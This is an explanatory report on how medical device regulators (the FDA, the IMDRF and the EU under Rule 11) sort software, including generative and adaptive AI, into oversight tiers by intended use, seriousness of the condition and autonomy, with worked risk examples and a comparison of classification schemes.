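# Tiering oversight of adaptive AI by its properties: lessons from medical device software regulation

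## What regulators approve, and why software that changes is a problem

Under medical device regulation, governments decide whether a product for diagnosing or treating patients may be sold, and what its maker must show first. Regulators require far more from makers of programmable pacemakers than from makers of tongue depressors. The general idea behind this is property-based tiering, which means setting the strictness of oversight by stated features of a system or its use, such as its autonomy or the severity of the harm it could do, instead of by product type or company.

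Software now does some of the diagnosing and treating in medicine, and a growing share of that software uses machine learning. Outside medicine, governments have to decide which features should determine the level of oversight for AI models that write code, give advice or operate a computer. Medical regulators have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Much of the shared international thinking comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators that writes non-binding documents.

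### What makes a product a medical device

US law defines a medical device mostly by its purpose. Under the statutory definition in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, an instrument, machine, implant or similar article is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body by non-chemical means. Congress has excluded some software, including some used for hospital administration. For the rest, the definition does not depend on the code, so a ten-line formula and a large neural network are both devices if a company offers them for diagnosing heart disease.

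Much therefore depends on a product's intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for in its specifications, instructions and other information. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, an entry in the government's online code of regulations, refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from the product's advertising, design or distribution as well as from its label. However, an authorised device does not acquire a new intended use solely because the firm knows that doctors are using it for that new purpose.

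Intended use also separates one device from another. The IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. A maker that sells the same program for reading skin photographs to both dermatologists and the public is therefore selling two devices.

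Generative AI, which produces new text or images resembling the data it learned from, makes the boundary harder to maintain. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, gives the example of an app that looks up whether a herb and a drug interact. The FDA generally chooses not to enforce its device rules against such an app because the risk is low. A generative version with the same stated purpose might direct the patient to a different combination of herb and drug, which is treatment advice the maker never declared. The FDA acknowledges that it may struggle to classify a generative device if the intended use is not well defined.

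### Classes, routes to market and risk

The FDA puts every device type into one of three classes, according to how much control it thinks is needed to assure safety and effectiveness. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* puts the number of generic types at about 1,700. A maker therefore usually finds its device's class by looking up the device's type, and the risk was judged when the FDA classified that type. The levels of risk and control below come from the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*.

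| Class | Risk | Controls | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low to moderate | General controls | Mostly exempt from review before sale |
| II | Moderate to high | General and special controls | Mostly 510(k) clearance |
| III | High | General controls and premarket approval | Mostly premarket approval |

General controls are baseline duties such as registering the business, reporting incidents and running a quality system. Special controls are extra requirements for particular Class II devices, and for a generative device they could include monitoring its performance after release.

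In the most common form of review, 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A novel device has no predicate, so if its risk is low to moderate, its maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify the new type of device. Most high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison to another device.

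The 510(k) comparison covers technology as well as intended use. The FDA thinks a generative device would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness than a non-generative predicate with the same intended use, which would count against equivalence.

Risk has a specific meaning in all this. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, treats risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A rare death and a common rash can both matter. Software complicates the probability half, because it mostly does harm through information: someone receives a wrong, late or missing output and acts on it. One way to write the chain out is

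P(harm) = P(wrong output) × P(someone acts on it) × P(the action does harm),

with each step conditional on the one before. Suppose a program recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 cases and a nurse catches nine in ten of those errors. A dangerous dose then reaches a patient once in 10,000 cases. Connect the program directly to the pump and the figure is once in 1,000, with no change in the program's accuracy or in the severity of an overdose. Part of the risk sits in the model, and part in the arrangement around it.

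### How an authorised product changes

The evidence in an application comes from testing a particular version of the software on particular patients. Suppose the maker of the program that reads skin photographs tests it on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma. Of those 100, 80 have lighter skin and 20 have darker skin. Version 1 catches 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, which is 90% in each group, and the regulator authorises it. The maker then retrains the model on more photographs. Version 2 catches 79 of the 80 and 11 of the 20. The total is still 90 out of 100, but detection among people with darker skin has dropped from 90% to 55%.

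Rereading the file on version 1 would not have revealed this. The old results apply to the new version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike, and only a new test that includes the right groups can show whether they do. A test result describes how a particular model performs on a particular population, and it can become outdated when either changes.

There are four ways for that to happen, and they differ in who knows about the change and who could check it.

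**Self-learning in use** means that the software adjusts itself to the data it processes. ISO, the international standards body, says in its machine learning guidance that a model can learn continuously from patient data and modify its own parameters. The IMDRF adds that a change can apply to a whole country, a single clinic or a single patient, so a hundred hospitals might start with the same device and end up with a hundred different ones. In a locked system, by contrast, the model stays fixed until the maker releases a new version. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any unlocked AI device.

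**Updates by the maker.** The company retrains the model or changes something around it. The FDA counts changes to prompts, retrieval strategies (how the device fetches documents for the model to draw on) and guardrails (filters on what goes in or comes out) among the ways a generative device evolves, according to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The maker knows about these changes in advance and can test them before release. It can also ask the FDA to review planned changes ahead of time, as described in the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

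**Changes by a supplier.** Many generative devices run on a model that belongs to another company, which may update it on its own schedule. The device maker may not control the update or know much about what changed. FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software already states that a manufacturer who uses it generally gives up control of the software's life cycle but remains responsible for safety. How a manufacturer should detect such a change is still unsettled, and Arnold & Porter list it among the questions on which the FDA sought comment in August 2026.

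**Drift with no change to the software.** Drift is a change in performance after release caused by changes in the data, the users or the underlying model. It can happen even when the code stays the same. The FDA lists shifts in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods as causes. Suppose that in its original test, version 1 of the skin program also raised false alarms for 90 of the 900 people without melanoma, so half of its 180 alarms were real. Then a publicity campaign brings in many worried but healthy people, and only one patient in 100 has melanoma. Out of 1,000 patients, the program now correctly flags 9 of the 10 with the disease and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 without it, so only one alarm in twelve is real. A doctor who learned to trust the alarms under the old conditions now trusts them too much.

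Drift is awkward for regulators because no event sets off a new check. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that design changes trigger verification after release under the FDA's quality rules, but a generative device's performance may drift without any discrete modification.

### The general-purpose model and the finished device

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The FDA calls this a foundation model, and its definition includes abilities the model was not specifically trained for. The finished device is the model together with its instructions, filters, data sources, settings and screen, as configured for users. The FDA notes that a tool for spotting tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot for discussing the resulting pathology report could both run on the same foundation model.

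Medical regulation applies to the finished device. The developer of a foundation model generally does not intend it for a medical purpose, so the model on its own is generally not a device. Whoever turns it into a diagnostic product becomes the manufacturer and has to produce the evidence. The FDA kept to this approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model itself.

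Regulators have a good reason to assess the finished device rather than the model alone. The same model can be harmless in a scheduling tool and dangerous in a dosing tool, and testing only the model would miss the filters, users and clinical setting, which all affect whether a wrong answer hurts anyone. But this arrangement puts the burden of proof on a company that may know little about its device's main component. The FDA expects device makers to have difficulty obtaining a foundation model's architecture, training methods and datasets. A single update from a model supplier can also change many finished devices at once, each with its own manufacturer and evidence file.

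Software that can do many things is also harder to test. A regulator can learn a lot about a conventional program that scores X-rays by testing it on a representative sample of them, but a chatbot accepts anything a user types. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the agency's concern that this kind of sampling may not be workable for generative devices, because the range of possible inputs and outputs is so wide. A narrow intended use helps if the maker can hold the model to it. Otherwise, the regulator has evidence about the intended use but little about what else the product will do when asked.

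### What a tier can rest on

A regulator who wants to sort AI systems into tiers has three sorts of feature to work with.

Properties of the use describe the situation in which people rely on the system, specifically how severe the consequences of an error would be and what role the output plays in the decision. The best-known international scheme for medical software, reproduced in the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, is a table that combines two such properties, the seriousness of the patient's condition and the significance of the software's output.

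Properties of the system belong to the software itself or to how its maker has set it up. They include autonomy (how far it acts without a person's approval), generality (how many kinds of task it can do), capacity to change, and capability, including dangerous capability such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Medical regulators recognize several of these. The IMDRF suggests that makers describe a device's degree of autonomy and whether it learns by itself, but it offers this as an aid to understanding risk and gives no guidance on classification. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) states that generative, autonomous or adaptive models "may warrant additional considerations".

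Proxies are easily measured quantities that a regulator uses in place of what it cares about. Examples are training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) and the size of the developer. A regulator can apply them before anyone knows what a model can do. They are useful only to the extent that they correlate with harm, and in medicine that correlation could be poor, because a small model that sets insulin doses can kill someone, while a huge one that books appointments probably won't.

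For most older devices, it hardly mattered whether regulators sorted by intended use or by the properties of the system. A regulator can infer nearly everything a glucose meter can do from its intended use, so sorting by use largely captured the system's properties too. With a general-purpose model, the stated use may cover only a small part of what the system can do, and the system may be different next month. Which of these features do the medical schemes sort by, and which have they been able to ignore because regulators could infer them from the intended use?

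## Sorting medical software by what its output is for and how serious the condition is

The best-known international scheme for medical software sorts it entirely by properties of its use. The scheme comes from the IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), which regulators usually call N12 after its document number. N12 covers software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software with a medical purpose that is not part of a hardware medical device. This includes a phone app that diagnoses a disease but not the code that runs an infusion pump's motor. Like the US definition of a device, the definition of SaMD does not depend on the technology inside.

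### The two-factor table

The maker starts by writing a definition statement that describes how significant the software's output is to a healthcare decision, how serious the patient's condition is, and what the software's core functions are. The first two determine the category. The description of core functions helps the maker manage later changes.

The IMDRF distinguishes three levels of significance:

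- Treat or diagnose: someone will act on the output immediately or in the near term. The software either detects or diagnoses a disease, or provides treatment by way of another device, a medicine or some other means.
- Drive clinical management: the output guides the next test or treatment. This level includes aids to diagnosis, risk prediction, triage and spotting early signs of disease.
- Inform clinical management: the output will not trigger any immediate or near-term action. The software might list treatment options or gather a patient's data in one place.

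It also distinguishes three states of the condition:

- Critical: accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. The patients may be fragile, and there may be little time to think about the output.
- Serious: accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary interventions, such as a biopsy, or irreversible long-term harm. The disease progresses at a moderate pace, and treatment is not usually urgent.
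- Non-serious: the disease progresses slowly and predictably, and minor, usually noninvasive treatment is enough.

The two factors together give a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| Significance of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Informs management | II | I | I |

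Simple arithmetic reproduces the table. Score each factor from 1 to 3, with 3 for "treat or diagnose" and for "critical". Then

category = max(1, significance + condition − 2).

Diagnosing a serious condition gives 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, or category III. A step down on one factor therefore cancels a step up on the other, so software that informs a doctor about a critical condition falls in the same category as software that treats a non-serious one. Regulators set this trade-off by judgment rather than estimating it from injury data.

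In the previous section's formula for the probability of harm, the significance of the output roughly represents the chance that someone acts on it. The state of the condition represents how bad the harm would be. Nothing in the table represents the chance of a wrong output. A stroke program that errs once in 1,000 scans and one that errs once in 20 are both in category IV. That is reasonable if the category is only used to decide how carefully to check a product, since nobody knows the error rate until they have checked. But it makes the category a poor guide to how dangerous a particular product is.

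In the draft that the IMDRF (2014) presented in March of that year, the top level covered software whose output was the "sole determinant", meaning the primary or only information for treating or diagnosing. The final version instead defines the level by how soon someone acts on the output. An emergency doctor might act within minutes on a score that is one of five things she has looked at, while a family doctor might wait a month and then act on the software's output alone. The draft would have ranked the family doctor's software above the emergency doctor's, and the final wording reverses that order.

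### Rules for applying the table

If the definition statement covers several conditions, the software goes in the highest category that any of them would give. The IMDRF's example is a program that combines test results to suggest diagnoses for kidney function, cardiac risk and anaemia. Some of these conditions may be non-serious, but the program is in category II because others are serious. This rule gives makers a reason to state a narrow use, and it is hard to apply to a model that can discuss any condition.

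A module keeps its own category inside a larger system. The IMDRF assigns category I to a program that collects carbon dioxide readings from a ventilator and sends them to a central database. Suppose a hospital adds a second program that reads the database and diagnoses respiratory failure. The second program could be in category IV, but the first stays in category I, even though a missing reading could now lead to a missed diagnosis. Software that only supplies inputs and has no medical purpose of its own, such as a searchable database, is not SaMD.

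The maker has to categorise the software again when a change alters the definition statement. Otherwise the category stays the same. The retrained skin program in the previous section would have kept its category even though it became much worse for people with darker skin. Separately from the table, the IMDRF expects makers to assess the risk of each change and to verify and validate it before release, but the category itself doesn't show whether a change has made the software worse.

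When lay people use software for a serious condition without support from specialised professionals, the condition counts as critical. This moves the software up one category, presumably because a lay user is less likely to catch a mistake. The rule doesn't change the category of software for non-serious or critical conditions.

### Skin lesions and some doubtful cases

N12 gives two examples of software for skin lesions. One program measures a lesion's fractal dimension (roughly, how irregular its structure is) and maps its growth to diagnose whether it is malignant. The IMDRF puts it in category IV. The other takes pictures, tracks growth or collects other data to supplement the information that a healthcare provider uses to make the diagnosis, and it is in category III. The condition is critical in both cases, so the categories differ because of what the output is for.

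The two examples use different methods, but the method doesn't affect the category. A maker could take the category IV program and, without changing its code, offer its output as one more piece of information for a dermatologist. The program would then be in category III. Its use in the clinic may not match that category, because the IMDRF warns that users can become habituated to software and rely on it too much. If a busy dermatologist accepts every verdict, the program is diagnosing in practice, but its category is still III. If the maker sells the diagnostic version to the public, the lay-user rule doesn't raise its category, because the program is already in the highest one.

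The skin examples at least follow the IMDRF's own definitions. Several others are hard to square with them.

| Software | IMDRF's category | What its rules could also support | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound therapy for tinnitus (ringing in the ears) | III | II | A minor intervention suggests a non-serious condition |
| Insulin dose calculator for people with diabetes | II | III or IV | Lay users, and a dose that they take soon afterwards |
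| Phone app that detects interrupted breathing and wakes the sleeper | III | IV | Lay users |
| Questionnaire and hearing test for self-assessment | I | II | Lay users |
| Wearable monitoring that identifies signs of infection in elderly patients | I | II or III | Spotting early signs counts as driving management, and the patients may be fragile |

The IMDRF places the tinnitus program in category III because it classifies the condition as serious. Yet it describes the product as being for tinnitus where minor therapeutic intervention is useful, and it lists a need for only minor intervention as one sign of a non-serious condition. If the condition were classified as non-serious, the program would fall in category II.

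The insulin calculator matters more because too much insulin can be fatal within hours. It works out a bolus dose, the insulin a person takes with a meal, from their food, blood glucose and planned exercise. The IMDRF classes it as an aid to treating a condition that is not normally time-critical. This puts it in category II, below the program that plays sounds to people with ringing ears. If patients use the calculator at home without professional support, the lay-user rule makes the condition count as critical, which raises the category to III. One could also argue that the software treats the condition rather than aiding treatment, since the patient injects the dose almost straight away. It would then belong in category IV.

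The IMDRF offers these examples only as illustrations, and it may have assumed that a clinician supervises the patients. But the classification depends on that assumption, which is missing from the one-line descriptions. Outsiders can't reliably reproduce how the IMDRF applied its own table, so two manufacturers with the same insulin calculator could easily classify it differently.

### What stays out of the category

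The IMDRF lists 16 aspects of software and its use that can raise or lower the danger to patients. The two factors in the table account for some of them, such as the type of disease and the fragility of the patient. They leave out many others, including the transparency of the software's inputs, outputs and methods, the strength of the clinical evidence, the complexity of the underlying model, the known specificity of the output (how well it avoids false alarms) and the way the maker distributes the product. The IMDRF calls these aspects important but says they "do not influence the determination of the category".

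The framework has to base the software's category on the description of its intended use, which reveals only some of the 16 aspects. It later treats the others as matters for the maker to deal with. For example, the maker should be open about the limits of its algorithm and data, so that users can question an output.

The user's ability to detect an error is on the list of 16 and isn't a factor in the table, but it appears in the definitions of the conditions. The IMDRF reasons that when treatment isn't urgent, the user has a chance to notice a wrong recommendation, and this is part of what makes a condition serious rather than critical. The scheme therefore uses the time available as a proxy for whether errors are detectable, regardless of how the software works. But extra time helps a nurse who can recheck a dose against a formula much more than it helps a user given a score that nobody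 can trace back through the neural network that produced it.

N12 states that its categories are not a regulatory classification. They do not imply particular controls, and the IMDRF says regulators would have to do further work before using the scheme to classify software for regulation. The IMDRF's later guidance on describing software (IMDRF, 2025) builds on N12 but does not change this. Any legal force the table has comes from national and European law.

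### EU Rule 11

The European Union has come closest to making the table law. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation sorts software into the regulation's four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the strictest). Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default, in IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs and changes in them could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

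The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, interprets the rule in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). The guidance dates from 2019, and the June 2025 revision made no substantive changes, according to *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (Sobande, 2025).

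The MDCG explains that Rule 11 was meant to mirror the IMDRF's framework, and it maps category IV to class III, category III to class IIb, and categories I and II to class IIa. The numbering is easy to misread because III is the highest class in Europe but the second-highest category in N12.

The wording of Rule 11 is broader than the conversion suggests. It refers to how bad the consequences of a decision may be, but it doesn't distinguish between software that makes a diagnosis and software that only informs one. The MDCG adds that distinction. One of its examples is a program that ranks the available chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation. A bad choice of chemotherapy could contribute to a death, so the rule's text alone points to class III. The MDCG puts the program two classes lower, in class IIa, because it only informs the management of a critical disease. The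 MDCG also narrows "may cause" by requiring that a decision based on wrong information be reasonably likely to cause the harm.

The IMDRF and the MDCG use the same table but classify two nearly identical products differently, because they disagree about how serious an irregular heartbeat is. The IMDRF puts software that analyses heart rate data as an aid to diagnosing arrhythmia in category II, which converts to class IIa. The MDCG treats the condition as critical and puts an app that analyses a user's heartbeat and guides a physician's diagnosis in class IIb.

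The MDCG considers the first part of Rule 11 applicable to nearly all software with a medical purpose, which leaves little software in class I. The few examples include an app that helps people conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people with communication disorders. This matters to companies because they must involve a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses devices) from class IIa upwards. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that an EU evaluation found "unnecessary up-classification" of software, particularly where it contributes only indirectly to clinical decisions.

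The European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 on 16 December 2025, as part of a wider revision of device law. The text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) borrows N12's vocabulary directly. Class I becomes the default for software with a clinical benefit, with these exceptions:

- Class III: output for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
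- Class IIb: output for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or output that drives clinical management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa: output for a non-serious situation, output that drives clinical management in a serious situation, or output that informs it in a critical or serious one.

Lawyers disagree about what this would do. The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects medical software to generally be in class I and calls that a fundamental change. The Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* argues that almost all of it would remain in class IIa or higher.

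The disagreement seems to be about what the words "in a non-serious situation" cover. Read literally, they cover every output for a non-serious condition. The other exceptions already deal with critical and serious conditions, so hardly anything would be left for the default class. Read alongside N12, the words refer only to treating or diagnosing, and software that drives or informs the management of a non-serious condition drops to class I. This second reading makes more sense of the default, but it would still move only two of the table's nine cells out of the classes that the MDCG gives them now. The word "fundamental" looks too strong on either reading.

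COCIR, a European trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. Inconsistencies in N12's examples support that complaint. The Commission can borrow the IMDRF's terms, but their meanings are still unsettled after twelve years of use.

The revision is not yet law, so the existing Rule 11 still applies. The European Parliament's public health committee has backed the revision with changes that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (25 November 2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

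### The US exclusion for decision support

US law takes a different approach. In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device altogether, so the FDA's device rules don't apply to it. The software has to meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and other law firms' summaries set out:

1. It is not for acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostic devices (tests on samples from the body), or patterns or signals from a signal acquisition system.
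2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical references.
3. It supports healthcare professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The criteria set the boundary by the kind of input, the user and whether the user can check the reasoning, not by the seriousness of the disease. Transparency, which the IMDRF left out of its category, therefore helps determine whether US device law applies at all. It is still a stated property, because the fourth criterion refers to what the maker intends the professional to be able to do. The software doesn't become a device if a doctor never opens the explanation.

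The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints that the previous version, from 2022, added conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA now considers time-critical use under the fourth criterion instead of the third. It fits better there, since a doctor with seconds to act can't review much. The IMDRF's definitions make the same link between time and error-checking.

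The FDA will also ease enforcement of device requirements for some software that gives a professional a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Software for patients and caregivers gets no such relief. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that existing digital health policies continue to apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device. Moving from a professional to a lay user can therefore bring a product into the regulatory system, a much bigger step than the one-category change in N12.

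*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI. A rule-based program can show the doctor the guideline it followed, whereas a language model can write a plausible justification that may not describe what produced its recommendation. The guidance leaves developers to work out whether such a justification counts as the "basis" that a professional can review.

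The FDA moved further from the IMDRF's work on 7 January, when it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of SaMD, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The guidance set out an approach that the IMDRF's members had agreed on. Its withdrawal may have little practical effect, because the FDA had said the guidance gave no recommendations for specific regulatory situations.

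### One product under each scheme

Consider­ing the skin program again, one version diagnoses melanoma from photographs and another supplements a dermatologist's own diagnosis. The chemotherapy program is a useful comparison if we assume that it works from written records and shows its reasons.

| Scheme | Skin program that diagnoses | Skin program that supplements a diagnosis | Program that ranks chemotherapy options |
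|---|---|---|---|
| N12 | Category IV | Category III | Category II |
| EU Rule 11 with current guidance | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| EU Rule 11 as proposed | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| United States | Device, probably a new type | Device, class II if it fits the type described below | Possibly not a device |

The European results follow N12. The MDCG confirms the first with its own example, a melanoma program that works with a laser scanner. The scanner alone is in class IIa, but the program is in class III because it diagnoses cancer and the strictest applicable rule determines the class.

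In the United States, both versions of the skin program are devices because they analyse medical images. Their class depends on the device type. In March 2026, the FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* moved certain skin-lesion devices from class III to class II. The reclassified type covers software-aided devices that physicians trained in skin cancer use alongside their own assessment. The supplementary version could qualify if its technology fits the type. The version that diagnoses by itself would not qualify, nor would an app for the public. Without a suitable predicate, the makers of these two would need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

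When the FDA lowered the class of these devices in March 2026, their N12 category stayed the same because melanoma was as serious as before. The FDA's class could fall because it reflects how much control the agency thinks a type of device needs, and the agency can revise that view. The agency also attached special controls. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Downgrades Skin Cancer Gadgets to Speed Up Doctor Tools*, these include clinical testing across the risk factors of the intended population, with subgroup analysis. A manufacturer in the lower class may therefore face more specific requirements than the class number suggests.

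The two schemes differ most on the chemotherapy program, which needs review by a notified body in Europe but may need no device review in the United States. The disease is equally deadly in both places, but American law gives more weight to a doctor's ability to read the program's reasons and disagree. Whether doctors actually do that is an empirical question that neither scheme resolves.

None of the entries for the skin program would change if its maker retrained the model but kept the stated use the same. N12 also puts software that reports a diagnosis to a doctor in the same row as software that provides treatment through a connected device, although only the doctor can stop to reconsider. Another EU provision, Rule 22, does separate some of these cases. In the MDCG's example, a program for treating depression is in class IIa if a specialist chooses the therapy after seeing its output,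 but in class III if it uses its own diagnostic feedback to adapt the treatment. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper goes further and makes independence of action one of the two axes of its grid.

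## Sorting by how independently the software acts

In January 2025, the IMDRF gave makers terms for describing how far software acts without human involvement. In August 2026, the FDA went further and outlined a scheme in which a device's independence would help determine how much evidence its maker must produce.

### Describing autonomy, explanation and change

The IMDRF's 2025 guidance on describing software, N81 for short, applies to software inside hardware devices as well as to SaMD. In it, the IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

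- Non-autonomous: a user considers the output when making their own decision.
- Supervised: the output affects care without anyone approving it, but a user is watching and can intervene or stop the device.
- Conditionally autonomous: the output affects care without a user in some cases and goes to a person in others.
- Autonomous: the output affects the next clinical action or decision without any user intervention.

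Supervised software is more independent than its name suggests, because it acts without prior approval. So a program that drafts a prescription for a doctor to sign would probably count as non-autonomous rather than supervised.

The IMDRF's main worked example is a conditionally autonomous machine learning program that reads health records, estimates each patient's risk of developing diabetes, and shows a clinician only the patients above a threshold. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have prediabetes, and the program flags 90 of them along with 60 healthy people. The clinician can correct the 60 false alarms but not the 10 misses, because those patients never appear on the list. The IMDRF thinks the risk is fairly low here, since prediabetes is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to spot it. The same design would be much more dangerous in a program that decides which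 brain scans a stroke specialist sees.

N81 also has three levels of explainability. At the highest level, users can evaluate both the logic and the output, as with a decision tree. At the middle level, they get a partial explanation, such as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result. At the lowest level, the software gives no explanation, or its logic is too complex for the intended audience. The level therefore depends partly on the audience, and a patient may be unable to follow the logic of a program that a radiologist can evaluate.

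The IMDRF asks how widely a change spreads, from a single patient to several countries, and whether the software itself, the user or the manufacturer controls it. None of these three kinds of control fits well when a supplier updates the general-purpose model inside someone else's device. The IMDRF recognises a similar problem with input data. It compares two programs that track Parkinson's symptoms, one using measurements from a regulated device and the other from a consumer wearable. The second may involve more hazards because the program's maker may have no control over how the wearable performs.

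These features inform a risk assessment but do not set a class. The IMDRF says that completely rigid categories may not be possible or useful, and its examples show that the importance of any one feature depends on the others. In one pair of examples, chemotherapy patients use pain-relief software alongside their medication, while osteoarthritis patients use it because they can't take other pain relief. The second use is riskier because those patients have nothing to fall back on if the software fails. In another pair, adding a clinician to the users of a heart failure monitor brings in expertise, but the maker then has to present the data well to two different audiences.

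To carry out the assessment, a maker takes each feature, asks why it matters for the intended use, and works out what could go wrong. The maker then has to estimate how likely harm is, which is difficult because experts haven't agreed on how to estimate the probability that software fails. The IMDRF suggests setting that probability to 1 and, if possible, estimating the rest. In the formula from the first section, this leaves

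P(harm) = 1 × P(someone acts on it) × P(the action does harm).

With the first term fixed, products differ in how likely a wrong output is to lead to action and how much harm follows. The FDA chose two similar axes the following year.

### The FDA's grid

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that it sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications and does not address whether the agency has legal authority for the approaches it discusses. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. That guidance could take a while. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued key guidance only years later.

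The paper's main proposal is to place each software function on a grid. The horizontal axis is what the function does, ranging from non-directive information, such as a score for someone's risk of heart disease, through information that directs action and action under supervision, to fully autonomous action. The vertical axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which Eglovitch describes as running from limited to severe. Risk rises towards the upper right.

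The placements below follow Innolitics' account, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised and lobbies for lighter testing before sale.

| The FDA's example | What the software does | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Gives advice | Low |
| Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain | Gives advice | High |
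| How to adjust basal insulin, the long-acting background dose | Gives advice | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts autonomously | Lower than in the stroke example |
| Starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke | Acts autonomously | High |

The grid applies to functions, not the models behind them, so using a language model doesn't determine where a function falls on it. Makers can use this when designing a product. For example, Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. The language model handles the conversation with the patient but doesn't have a doctor's independence.

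### Why advice can rank above action

A regulator could worry more about a chatbot's opinion on chest pain than about a program that writes prescriptions by itself. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose each program is used 100,000 times and makes one wrong decision in every 100 uses.

The chest pain program wrongly reassures 1,000 people. If 80% of them follow the advice and stay home, and one in 20 of those dies or suffers lasting damage, 40 people are seriously harmed. The antibiotics program issues 1,000 wrong prescriptions, and all of them go through. If one in 1,000 causes a serious reaction, one person is seriously harmed.

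Independence has a limited effect in this example because people already follow most of the advice. If every wrong reassurance took effect automatically, injuries would rise only from 40 to 50. Independence matters much more when someone competent checks the advice. If a nurse reviewed each case and caught nine in ten errors, there would be 5 injuries, and removing the nurse would raise that to 50. So the importance of the horizontal axis depends on how often people catch mistakes, which regulators would have to learn from experiments on human supervision.

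One function clearly outranks another on the grid only if it is further along one axis and at least as far along the other. The stroke orders outrank the strep prescriptions on this test, but the grid doesn't settle how to rank the chest pain program against the antibiotics program, because the first is higher up and the second is further to the right. The IMDRF's table resolves such cases by letting a step on one factor cancel a step on the other. The FDA hasn't said how much a step on one axis counts against a step on the other, and Covington notes that it doesn't say how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring or how the regions relate to Classes I to III.

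### When information starts to direct action

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personalised or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an output less directive either.

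This rule is sensible because language models are good at rewording. If the word "should" pushed a product into a stricter tier, a maker could avoid that tier by having the model output "many people in your situation find it helpful to rest at home", which patients would take as the same advice.

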